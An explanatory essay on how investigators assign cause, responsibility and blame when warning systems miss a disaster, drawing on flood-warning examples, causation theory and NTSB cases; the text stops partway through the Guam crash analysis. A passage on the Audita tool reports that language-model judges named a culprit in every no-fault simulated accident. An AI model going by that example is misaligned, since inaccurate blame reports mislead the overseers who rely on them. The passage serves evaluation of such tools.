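# Assigning causation when a human-machine warning system misses a catastrophe

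## What is a human-machine warning system, and what counts as a miss?

A human-machine warning system is a set of instruments, computer programs and people that work together to turn signs of danger into a warning someone can act on. Weather services use these systems for tornadoes and floods, pilots use them in the cockpit, and intelligence agencies use them for attacks. Instruments and software do most of the constant monitoring and leave most of the judgment to people, so a warning usually has to pass through both before it reaches anyone in danger. When a catastrophe happens without a useful warning, investigators have to determine which part of the system caused the failure. They often disagree, partly because several parts may have failed in the same event and partly because people mean different things by "cause".

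UNDRR, the United Nations disaster-reduction office, defines an early warning system in *Early warning system* as having four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. A failure in any one of them can make the whole system fail.

### The warning chain

Consider an invented flood warning service for a river with a campsite on its bank.

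A gauge upstream measures the height of the river every few minutes and sends each reading to the forecasting office. Software there compares the reading with a fixed level, say 3 metres, and puts a flag on the duty forecaster's screen if the river is higher. The forecaster considers the flag alongside the rain radar and other available information, decides whether a flood is coming, and if so recommends a warning to the flood agency. A manager there, working under the agency's procedures, decides whether to warn the public, in what words and how soon. Any warning then goes to the campsite warden, who can wake the campers and walk them uphill.

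That sequence is the warning chain: hazard, sensor, software, human analyst, organization, and finally the person able to act. In practice, people also phone each other, information flows backwards, and some chains leave links out. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) describes two Swiss systems that differ in which links they include. In the Illgraben valley, vibration sensors and radar devices detect a debris flow already on its way down and automatically switch on sirens and red lights 5 to 15 minutes before it arrives, which leaves no time to consult anyone. At Preonzo, where a mountainside was slowly coming loose, the automatic part of the system alerted a team of experts, who had days to decide whether to evacuate the factories below.

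### Hits, misses and false alarms

If a flood comes and a flood warden gets an effective warning in time, the warning system has scored a hit. The system is also correct if no flood comes and the service gives no warning. A false alarm is a warning given when no hazard was present. A miss is a real hazard for which no effective warning reached someone able to act in time.

That last definition depends on what "effective" and "in time" mean. Until October 2007, the US National Weather Service officially counted a tornado warning as a hit even if forecasters issued it after the tornado had touched down. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, point out that a service could warn of every tornado only after it formed and still have a perfect score. They therefore count late warnings separately. In 2011, forecasters warned of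 70% of tornadoes beforehand, 8.5% while the tornado was on the ground, and 21% not at all. The miss rate that year was 21% if late warnings count as hits, and about 30% if they count as misses.

The same event can also be a hit in one place and close to a miss a few miles away. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) covers the flash flood that struck central Texas on July 4, 2025. According to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026), the inspectors found that one hard-hit community got a timely warning while another just downstream got dangerously short notice. There is no single answer to whether the service missed that flood, so an investigator has to ask who needed the warning and by what time.

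### Thresholds and base rates

The 3-metre level in the invented service is a threshold, the level of evidence at which a machine, person or organization passes on a warning. The forecaster and the agency also have thresholds, though perhaps nobody has written them down.

No threshold is free of error, because the evidence for real floods overlaps with the evidence for harmless high water. Most floods start with a high reading at the gauge, but now and then a side stream joins below the gauge and floods the campsite after a modest one. And plenty of high readings come to nothing. Suppose that over the years the service sees 1,000 nights of heavy rain, and the campsite floods on 20 of them. That 2% is the base rate, meaning how often the hazard is present among all the cases examined. With the gauge working on every night, the record at three different thresholds might look like this:

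| Software flags the river above | Floods flagged | Floods missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| 3.0 m | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| 2.5 m | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 metres to 2.5 catches one more flood but raises 98 more false alarms. It adds so many because harmless nights are much more common than floods. If the campsite flooded on 200 of the 1,000 nights, the same software at the 3-metre setting would raise about 180 true flags and 40 false ones, and the forecaster would come to think it was excellent.

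Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies such trade-offs, separates the threshold from the quality of the evidence. Quality means how far apart the average readings for floods and non-floods are, compared with how much the readings scatter. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error, misses or false alarms, but increases the other. Only better evidence, such as a second gauge on the side stream, can reduce both. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that researchers can apply the theory to a human, a machine or the two together, which lets them compare all three using the same measures.

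US tornado warnings show the trade-off between misses and false alarms at national scale. Brooks and Correia found that the share of tornadoes warned in advance fell from about 0.70 in 2011 to about 0.50 in 2013–16. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes. False alarms also fell, and by their measure the underlying skill of the forecasts did not change. They conclude that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before warning, probably in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. This is an inference from the statistics, since they do not cite an instruction to forecasters, and the default length of a warning also shrank from 45 to 30 minutes at about the same time, which would have reduced detections anyway. But the tornadoes were of similar strength and duration before and after, and warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had come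 under no such pressure, hardly changed, so a higher threshold for warning fits the evidence rather well.

This pattern seems to have lasted. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but consistently fell short of its goals for detection and lead time. Some misses are therefore an expected result of the warning threshold someone chose, and whether that choice was reasonable depends on how much harm misses and false alarms each cause.

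### The arithmetic of a chain

Each link in the invented service passes on most of the true signals that reach it. Let the gauge register 95% of floods, the software flag 90% of those, the forecaster pass on 80% of the true flags, and the agency send out 70% of the warnings that the forecaster recommends. The chance that a warning reaches the warden is the product of the four:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.48

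Every link works at least 70% of the time, yet the warden hears about fewer than half of the floods. Raising the agency's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts that share to 62%. Adding a second, independent gauge, so that either can trigger the software, lifts it only to 50%, because the first link already works well and improves only from 0.95 to 0.9975.

Flood researchers have used this kind of multiplication. *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* (Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao, 2006) tested a British formula that multiplies the damage households could in principle avoid by four fractions: the share of people warned in time, the share available to respond, the share able to, and the share who respond effectively. In its surveys of flooded English households, only 38% of residents had received anything they regarded as a warning,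 official or informal. Warned residents saved belongings worth £2,373 on average, and the rest still saved £1,552, because many people looked at the water and acted on their own judgement. A miss is therefore distinct from the harm that follows it, since some of that harm would have happened even with a warning and some people escape without one.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure describes how the link performs during a real hazard, and performance on a quiet day can be a poor guide to that. At Preonzo, the moving rock destroyed the sensors measuring it. Sättele and colleagues estimate that one day before the collapse of May 15, 2012, each sensor had a 0.4 chance of having failed. Similarly, the storm that floods the campsite may also cut the gauge's phone line and overload the forecaster with calls from elsewhere.

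The links also affect one another. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor and the person who checks it as one detection system. They showed that the setting that gives the monitor its own best balance of detections and false alarms, which designers usually choose, is not the best one for the pair. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes how designers set the threshold low for fear of misses, which produces many false alarms when the base rate is low, and the operator starts to ignore the machine. In the invented service, suppose a lower threshold raises the software's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95, but the extra false flags reduce the forecaster's from 0.8 to 0.7. The success rate of the whole chain then drops from 48% to 44%, even though the software has improved.

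### Where the signal stopped

Out of 1,000 floods, the original chain would warn the warden of 479. The other 521 would be misses, which fall into four kinds according to where the signal stopped.

- *Nothing was sensed* (50 floods). The gauge was broken or in the wrong place, and no later link had anything to work with.
- *The software did not flag it* (95 floods). The reading arrived, but it stayed under the threshold, or a programming error lost it.
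- *A person dismissed it* (171 floods). The flag appeared and the forecaster judged it to be false, or never looked.
- *A warning was raised and not acted on* (205 floods). The forecaster recommended a warning and the agency stopped, softened or delayed it because of its rules, ranks, priorities or beliefs. This is organizational filtering.

The agency is the weakest link, and it accounts for 205 of the 521 misses, or 39%. In the other 61%, the signal never reached the agency. An investigator who blames the agency for a missed flood because of its poor record will therefore be wrong about three times in five. Averages help in deciding where to spend money on repairs, but to explain a single event the investigator needs the gauge log, the record of flags and the messages from that night.

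*Reliability in Flood Incident Management Planning* (von Lany, Barnes and colleagues, 2009) examines the June 2007 floods in the English city of Hull. Staff could not start up their computer systems and had lost the rainfall radar data, but neither failure made much difference to how the service performed. A severe flood warning went out late because the team was short-staffed, communications were weak and the procedures manual was confusing.

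At Preonzo the contrast between machine and human links is even sharper, at least in a model. Sättele and colleagues put the technical reliability of the automatic part at 0.988, then simulated the experts with simple rules. A cautious decision-maker evacuates once 20% of the sensors predict a collapse for the next day, and a risk-tolerant one waits for 50%. Both also evacuate if too few sensors are still working. However many sensors the researchers gave the risk-tolerant decision-maker, the chance of an evacuation on the right day never rose above 0.85. Real experts do not follow rules this crude, so the exact figure matters less than the existence of a limit that more sensors did not raise. Caution can also lead to evacuating too early, as when the real experts ordered an evacuation on May 7, eight days before the rock fell, and called it off a day later.

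Whether a case is of the fourth kind depends partly on how clear the message was. If the warden gets a clear message at midnight and goes back to sleep, the chain's warning counts as a hit and the deaths need another explanation. If the message read "river levels may rise in places", it was probably not an effective warning, and the agency's wording is part of the miss.

### Cause, contributing factor, blame and liability

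After finding where the signal stopped, we still have to ask why it stopped and who should be held responsible. Suppose the gauge has been sticking for a month and has produced twenty false flags. The forecaster reported the fault, but a manager postponed the repair. One night a true flag appears, the forecaster closes it without checking the radar, and the campsite floods. People can reach four different verdicts about this case, and they often confuse them.

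The forecaster's dismissal of the flag led to the miss, so it is a cause. The postponed repair is a contributing factor because it made the miss more likely but was not the main cause. Blame is a moral judgement about what someone should have done, given what they knew and what they were able to do. Many people would blame the manager more than the forecaster. A court decides legal liability by asking whether the law imposed a duty, whether someone breached it and who must pay. The agency might have to pay for its employee's mistake even if nobody behaved badly. A statute might also protect the agency from liability when someone did behave badly.

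A person can deserve blame without having caused the miss. For example, a forecaster who sleeps through a shift on a night when the gauge has failed and no flag appears deserves blame, but if the flag was the only thing to respond to, the forecaster did not cause the miss.

Aviation rules separate cause from blame. *Annex 13* (2024), the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for accident investigations, states that the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. It defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions "which led to the accident or incident", and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Identifying either one does not imply fault or liability.

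The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, does not think a definition is enough protection. In *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023), it argues that the word "cause" invites over-simplification and that accident reports should speak only of contributing factors. The worry is fair, since a newspaper that reads "the cause was the forecaster's decision" will not print the definition next to it. But a report that lists a dozen contributing factors side by side can leave the reader unable to tell which of them, if corrected in time, would have got the campers out.

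## What does it mean to say that one part caused the miss?

An investigator needs a test for causation to pick the failure that mattered out of a dozen. The usual one is the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Closing the flag caused the miss if the campers would have got their warning had the forecaster left it open. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, describes this as the most widely accepted test in law and points out that it never yields just one cause. A spark sets fire to a leaf only if the leaf is dry and the air contains oxygen, so the dry weather and the oxygen pass the test too.

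That is untidy but manageable, because an investigator can ignore conditions that nobody could have changed. A more serious problem is that sometimes nothing counts as a cause under the test.

### Two failures, each enough

Suppose that one night the gauge is dead and the duty forecaster is asleep. Repairing only the gauge would produce a flag that the sleeping forecaster wouldn't see, and waking only the forecaster would leave them with no flag to see. The campers would go unwarned either way, so under the but-for test neither failure caused the miss. The miss is overdetermined, meaning that several failures were each enough to produce it, so repairing one alone would not prevent it.

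In Fischer's legal version, a rental company fails to fix a car's brakes, and the driver injures a pedestrian after failing to use them. The company can argue that working brakes wouldn't have helped because the driver never touched the pedal, and the driver can argue that braking wouldn't have helped because the brakes didn't work. Both arguments are correct, so the pedestrian has no one to sue.

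Warning chains are prone to this because any one broken link is enough for a miss. At the success rates of the invented flood service, 521 of 1,000 floods end in a miss. If the links fail independently, only one link was going to fail in about 403 of those misses, and at least two were in the other 118. So in nearly a quarter of the misses, no single repair would have got the warning through. Real links often fail together in a storm, which raises this share.

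Sorting misses by where the signal stopped doesn't show whether something later would also have failed. The signal stopped at the gauge in 50 of the 521 misses, but a working gauge would have led to a warning in only about 25 of those. In the rest, something later in the system would have failed anyway.

### The NESS test

Legal theorists have proposed a replacement called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the result, and the set would not be sufficient without it.

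To apply it to the dead gauge, we list three facts about that night: the campsite flooded, nobody phoned the warden, and the gauge was dead. Together they are enough for a miss, but without the dead gauge they are not, so the dead gauge is a cause. Replacing the dead gauge with the sleeping forecaster shows that the forecaster's being asleep was also a cause. Each set leaves out the other failure because, if both were included, either could be removed and the rest would still be enough for a miss.

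In *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), Wright defends the test against its critics and describes overdetermined cases with several omissions as the most conceptually difficult type of causation case. Most overdetermined misses are of this type.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". In an example adapted from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone is not, so the test seems to make the poisoning a cause of her death, even though the gunshot killed her. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern agrees that this condition matters, but doesn't see how adding it makes the set any more sufficient, since once Pamela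 has drunk the tea she dies whether or not the condition holds. And if we add that condition, why not also add that she had no natural immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote?

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid the word by writing the causal model down first. The investigator chooses a set of variables and gives an equation for each, stating how it depends on the others. For the flood service, let G be 1 if the gauge works, A be 1 if the forecaster is awake, and M be 1 if there is a miss. The equation is

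M = 1 if G = 0 or A = 0, and otherwise M = 0.

A failure is then an "actual cause" of the miss if it meets three conditions.

1. The failure and the miss both happened.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a change to other variables, under which the miss depends on the failure. With the failure in place, the miss must still occur under that contingency, even if we put variables on the path between the two back to their actual values.
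3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. A dead gauge together with a sneeze doesn't qualify.

The dead gauge passes the test under the contingency that the forecaster is awake, because a working gauge would then lead to a warning and a dead one to a miss. The forecaster's sleep also passes, under the contingency that the gauge works.

The second half of condition 2 handles cases in which one potential cause takes effect before another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, and the definition gives the same result, provided the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hit. His rock didn't hit, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle would not have shattered without Suzy's throw.

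The flood service has the same feature. We can add one variable for whether a flag appeared and another for whether the forecaster ignored a flag. A miss then occurs if no flag appeared or if the forecaster ignored one. That night there was no flag, so the forecaster ignored nothing. We have to imagine a working gauge for the forecaster's sleep to matter, but condition 2 lets us hold fixed the fact that nobody ignored a flag. If a flag appears and nobody ignores it, the equations give a warning, so the forecaster's sleep fails the test while the dead gauge still passes.

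Two reasonable models of the same night give different answers. Both failures are causes in the three-variable model, but only the gauge failure is a cause in the five-variable model. The second answer fits the common-sense view that the sleeping forecaster deserves blame but is not a cause. It also matches a 1928 Alabama Supreme Court decision about a rental car with bad brakes. The court held that the rental company's negligence had not caused the accident, since the driver had failed to apply the brakes. Fischer doubts that the judges in such cases noticed the underlying problem, and other courts have ruled differently. A Montana court heard a case about a bank that hid information from a customer whose business might have failed anyway in a poor economy. The court dropped the but-for test and let the jury decide whether the bank's silence was a "substantial factor" in the loss.

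Halpern's definition doesn't determine which model is right. He regards that as a strength, because many disputes about causes are really disputes about the model. I would not expect investigators to write equations, but they could state which model they are using. The five-variable model is better for finding out what stopped the signal, but the three-variable model is safer for deciding what to fix before the next flood, because it keeps the sleeping forecaster on the list of problems.

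### Degrees of responsibility and the Shapley value

All of these tests give a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. If something is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. Something that is not a cause gets 0. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

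Suppose a warning system has one analyst and two sensors. A warning needs the analyst and at least one sensor, and all three failed on the night of the disaster. As in the three-variable model, we ignore where the signal stopped. The analyst becomes decisive once we repair one sensor, so k is 1 and the analyst's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Either sensor becomes decisive once we repair the analyst, so each sensor also gets 1/2.

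The Shapley value gives a different answer. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. The calculation starts with all three parts broken, and they are repaired one at a time. There are six possible orders of repair, and in each one, the part whose repair first lets the warning through gets full credit. Each part's Shapley value is its average credit over the six orders.

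If we repair the analyst first, the outcome doesn't change until we repair a sensor, and that sensor gets the credit. This happens in two of the six orders, one for each sensor. In the other four, at least one sensor already works when we repair the analyst, so the analyst gets the credit. The Shapley value is therefore 2/3 for the analyst and 1/6 for each sensor.

The two measures behave differently again if fewer parts fail:

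| What failed | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst and both sensors | Analyst 1/2, each sensor 1/2 | Analyst 2/3, each sensor 1/6 |
| Both sensors only | Each sensor 1 | Each sensor 1/2 |
| Analyst and one sensor | Analyst 1, sensor 0 | Analyst 1, sensor 0 |

Degree of responsibility measures how close a part was to making the difference. A value of 1/2 means that one other repair would have made the part decisive. The values don't have to add up to 1 (in the first row they add up to 1.5), so they aren't percentages of a whole. Shapley values do add up to 1 because they divide a fixed total, which makes them a natural choice for splitting a bill. The analyst gets a larger share than a sensor because each sensor has a backup and the analyst doesn't.

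But the split depends on how we count the parts. If one contractor maintains both sensors, the contractor's share is 1/3 when we count the sensors separately and 1/2 when we count them as one part. Counting them as one part also lowers the analyst's share from 2/3 to 1/2. With ten dead sensors counted separately, the analyst's share is 10/11. The analyst's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in all of these cases.

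The formula 1/(k + 1) is also a choice. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. Some psychological experiments suggest that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original formula. Later experiments suggest that people also consider how many different ways someone could be made decisive.

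Neither number is the share of blame, mostly because neither depends on anyone's conduct. The analyst gets 1/2 or 2/3 whether the failure was due to drink, a heart attack or a manager who had cancelled the night shift.

### Blame and what the person knew

Under Chockler and Halpern's separate definition of blame, blame also depends on what a person knew. A person's degree of blame for an outcome is their average degree of responsibility for it across the situations they thought possible when they acted, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

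Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows who has the live ones. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame for a missed warning depends heavily on whose knowledge we use, and when. A forecaster who closes a true flag on a night when everything else works has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the miss. But at the 3-metre setting only 27% of flags are real, so if the flag was all the forecaster had to go on, the degree of blame is 0.27. Suppose the forecaster's job included checking the radar, which would have raised the chance of a flood to 90%. The degree of blame is then 0.9 if we use what the forecaster should have known, and 1 if we use what everybody knew the next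 morning. Halpern notes that different legal theories have treated all three states of knowledge as relevant, so an inquiry that doesn't specify which it is using can reach almost any verdict.

This is still a narrower idea than blame in the ordinary moral sense. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and available alternatives, and accept that a moral judgement needs both.

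### Causing something by not acting

A miss is an omission. The harm comes from the river, and the investigator has to explain why nobody gave an effective warning. But a huge number of people didn't warn the campsite, including the duty forecaster, an off-duty forecaster at home, and a motorist who crossed the bridge upstream and saw the water. If any of them had phoned, the campers would have got out, so under the but-for test they are all causes.

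Halpern discusses the same problem in a hospital with 100 doctors. One is assigned to treat a patient called Billy but forgets, and Billy stays ill. Any of the other 99 could also have treated him, but nobody wants to call them causes. The assignment, rather than any medical fact, distinguishes the doctor who forgot from the rest.

An investigator can leave the other 99 out of the model. Alternatively, the investigator can rank situations by how normal they are and consider only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. This allows a change in which a doctor treats an assigned patient instead of neglecting them, which is more normal, but excludes one in which a doctor treats somebody else's patient, which is less normal. "Normal" here covers what usually happens, what morality requires and what people have agreed to do.

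So a causal finding already includes a norm about who should have acted. Norms apply to equipment as well. In Halpern's example, a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash. A court could judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but would blame the circumstances if the belt met the standard and the forces were extreme. Likewise, if a river gauge washed away in a flood larger than its specification required it to survive, investigators would blame the flood and then look at whoever wrote the specification.

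Halpern admits that anyone free to choose what counts as normal can make any causal claim come out false. An agency could defend itself by arguing that its forecasters normally ignore flags at three in the morning. Investigators can probably best prevent this by naming the norm and its source, such as a statute, job description or written procedure, so that others can dispute it.

### Grading causes among several agents

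*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) turns much of this theory into software of the same name, for investigating accidents that involve groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors sending each other commands. Each sender signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it was acting on. The system stores the messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

After an accident, the software discards any command whose effects never reached the harm, which excludes cases like Billy's rock. It grades the remaining commands using a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, in which a cause can be a group of events. If two commands were each enough to cause the accident, the cause is the pair, and each command gets a grade of 1/2. An omission, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required order to halt, has its own variable. The software then reruns the incident without the supposed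 cause to check that the harm no longer occurs. Finally, it checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance, and it finds an agent culpable only if the agent both broke such a duty and was a cause.

Du and Chen tested this on a simulated factory and on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers and a verifier. A solver and the aggregator jointly caused 95–98% of the failures, so a method that names a single culprit would have missed one of the causes in those cases. They also ran 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, while language models acting as judges named one every time, even though the prompt listed "NONE" as a possible answer.

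On the mathematics team, Audita's best version had an error of 0.159, against 0.223 for a method based on the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language-model judge. These scores need careful reading because the researchers measured error as distance from Chockler and Halpern's degrees, restricted to agents that had broken a duty. The Shapley value is a different quantity, so the method based on it was bound to do somewhat worse on this measure. A more telling result is that the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases when Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it.

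To make their simulated accidents realistic, Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US workplace-safety agencies. Eleven involved a wrong command at a single point, and another eleven involved a missing safeguard, such as when nobody had locked out a machine before maintenance. Seven were unexpected start-ups during maintenance, six involved a pre-empted command or a defeated protection, six were mixtures, and one was an error passed down a chain of command. None of the accidents was overdetermined, because whenever a record described several failures, all of them were necessary for the accident.

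If that held for missed warnings, the but-for test would be enough for nearly every investigation, but I doubt that it holds. A robot usually injures someone only if several protections fail at once, so repairing any one of them would have prevented the accident. A warning chain is different because a single failure is enough to stop the warning. Fischer's review of court cases found that overdetermination comes up "with surprising frequency" when people sue manufacturers for failing to warn them. In a typical case, the label lacked a necessary instruction and the user never read the label. Short accident reports may also understate how often this happens, because someone who has found one sufficient explanation has little reason to look for another.

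### Would a warning have saved them?

Even with one clear failure, somebody has to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. Fischer explains why this is harder for omissions than for acts. If a spark from a steam engine starts a fire, we can look for evidence that the spark landed where the fire began. If the complaint is that the railway failed to fit a device to catch sparks, we also have to ask whether the device would have caught that one. If the complaint is that the manufacturer never warned the railway to fit the device, we also have to ask whether the railway would have read and obeyed the warning. Each step adds a guess, and guesses about what people would have done are the least reliable. Survivors tend to testify that they would have heeded a warning, and some courts refuse to hear this testimony as self-serving speculation.

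An American civil court normally asks the injured person to prove that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. This can be hard to prove. In a 1920 case, a barge captain who could not swim fell overboard and drowned. The barge carried no life buoys, but he sank before anyone could have thrown one, and the court found no evidence that a buoy would have helped. Judges often relax the rule. When a precaution exists to prevent exactly the kind of accident that happened, they may let a weak case go to the jury, or presume that the precaution would have worked unless the defendant shows otherwise. Fischer regards this as a policy decision because the facts alone can't settle it.

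The Texas legislature hired investigators to examine the deaths of 25 campers and two counselors at Camp Mystic in the July 2025 flood in Kerr County. According to ABC13's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026), the investigators found that the camp lacked the written emergency plans that the state required, and that adequate evacuation measures, which it also lacked, "could have prevented" the deaths. The National Weather Service sent a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. The camp's director, Richard Eastland, who also died, called his son for help shortly after 3 a.m. The investigators said that in the time between, the camp could have told the campers to move to higher ground.

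"Could have" is weaker than "would have". It means that there was a warning and enough time to act on it, not that any particular child would have got up the hill in the dark.

The last step, getting a warning to the cabins and acting on it, also looks overdetermined. Camp leaders had taken away the counselors' phones and given them no radios, so a warning could not easily reach the cabins. The only emergency instructions in the cabins were to shelter in place, and nobody had given the counselors any duties in an evacuation. Counselors with phones might still have followed those instructions and stayed inside, and better instructions might not have helped if the counselors didn't know in time that they needed them. Applying the but-for test to each failure separately could therefore easily lead to the conclusion that neither was a cause.

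This matters less to a legislature than it would to a court. Lawmakers deciding whether to require evacuation plans and working radios at camps need to know only that these improve the chances of getting children out, and they can require both. The Texas committee said that laws passed in 2025 had already dealt with every deficiency in the report except the counselors' inability to reach the camp's owners, which it promised to address in the session beginning in January 2027. A court deciding whether to award damages for one child's death would have to ask what would have happened in that child's cabin.

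## When is a miss traced to the sensor or its software?

At Camp Mystic, a warning existed, but people failed to get it to the cabins. In other accidents, the equipment that should have raised the alarm does not. To show that the equipment failed and so caused the miss, an investigator has to find out at least what signal reached it and why it produced no warning.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has answered those questions for a metro train and an airliner, and is now working on them for a fire truck. It ends each investigation with a statement of probable cause, usually followed by contributing factors. These statements show how much of a miss the agency attributes to the equipment.

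### A track circuit that lost a train

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. An automatic control system was supposed to keep the trains apart. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the system was commanding the moving train to travel at 55 mph until the impact.

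The system located trains by dividing the track into sections, each with its own electrical circuit. A transmitter at one end of a section sent a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. When a train entered, its wheels and axles short-circuited the rails, the signal stopped arriving, and a relay dropped to mark the section as occupied. The design is meant to be fail-safe, because a broken wire or a dead transmitter also stops the signal, and the following train halts unnecessarily.

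This design fails when the receiver picks up a false signal that resembles the real one, as happened at Fort Totten. Transistors in the transmitter gave off stray pulses, which engineers call parasitic oscillation. The pulses leaked through the metal rack that held the equipment, reached the receiver at the right frequency, and kept the relay in its "vacant" position while a train stood on the track.

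Five days before the crash, a crew had replaced one of the parts that connect the circuit to the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get the circuit working again. From then on, the pulses were strong enough to make the circuit miss almost every train, though in later tests they did no harm at 30% or 60%. No driver is on record as reporting the problem, and the alarms it set off in the control center were lost among about 8,000 a week from circuits across the network. Trains got through because a train that the system can't detect receives no speed command, which counts as 0 mph. They slowed down, coasted into the next section and were detected again. But train 214, following close behind another train, entered at only about 25 mph and stopped entirely inside the faulty section.

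The physical evidence for this was unusually good. After the crash, the relay still indicated that the track was empty, though two wrecked trains were on it. After workers cleared the wreckage, investigators laid a wire with the electrical resistance of an axle across the rails at three points in the faulty section and in each of the five sections before it. The five earlier sections detected the wire every time, but the faulty section detected it at the transmitter end, only occasionally at the receiver end, and never in the middle.

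Metro's engineers had seen a similar failure in June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train and two drivers in turn had to brake by hand. The drivers estimated that they stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of the train ahead. The engineers never found a definite cause, but they realized that a circuit could pass a test at its ends and still miss a train in the middle, so they issued a bulletin instructing technicians to test the middle as well. Four years later, none of the technicians whom the NTSB interviewed knew the procedure. The instruction they used dated from 1982 and called for a single test near the transmitter, the one place where the Fort Totten circuit still worked. A maintenance crew ran that test on the day the new part went in, and the circuit passed.

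The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the circuit's electronics and Metro's failure to use the better test routinely. That test would have found the fault.

One witness's account conflicts with the second half of that finding. The leader of the crew that installed the part said the circuit had passed her tests at three points, including the middle. If she was right, the better test would have changed nothing. But she also said the circuit detected the first train of the morning, and the recorded data show it didn't. Her supervisor had seen her test at two points but never at three. The circuit was also flickering between "occupied" and "vacant" while the crew worked, so the relay might have dropped by chance just as she laid the wire. The NTSB's version seems more likely, although the data from that morning were too erratic to confirm or refute her account of the test.

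The driver of train 214 was driving by hand, against the rules, and well below the authorized speed. At a higher speed the train might have coasted clear like the others. His slow driving arguably passes the but-for test, yet the NTSB did not list it as a cause or contributing factor. It noted that congestion could have slowed a train at that spot in automatic mode too.

### An alarm the FAA had suppressed

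The equipment in Guam had no fault. On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about 3 miles short of the island's airport while approaching at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes a program in the approach radar called the minimum safe altitude warning. The program compares the altitude that each aircraft transmits with the terrain and the correct approach path, and alerts a controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be.

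The radar was detecting flight 801, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had set the software to suppress every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The software covered a radius of 55 miles, so it could raise an alarm only in the outermost mile. This ring made up less than 4% of the covered area, and the airport was far from it.

The Guam facility had requested the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alarms. It took effect in February 1995, and a new version of the software carried it over in April 1996. The FAA could not give the NTSB the specific reasons for the change. FAA inspectors had noted the suppression in 1995 as an "informational" item that required no follow-up. They inspected the facility again in April 1997 and didn't mention the suppression.

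The FAA already had reason to be careful with this setting. In 1989 a USAir jet struck transmission cables while approaching Kansas City, in an area where the same kind of software was set not to issue warnings. The NTSB recommended keeping such areas as small as possible. The FAA changed its guidance, and in January 1994 the NTSB closed the matter as satisfactorily resolved. That same month, the FAA's technical center sent Guam the software with the 54-mile gap.

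To find out what difference the suppression had made, the technical center simulated the flight with the gap removed. This is a counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a preserved system with one element changed to see whether it would have given the warning. In the simulation, the alarm went off when the aircraft was at 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before the crash.

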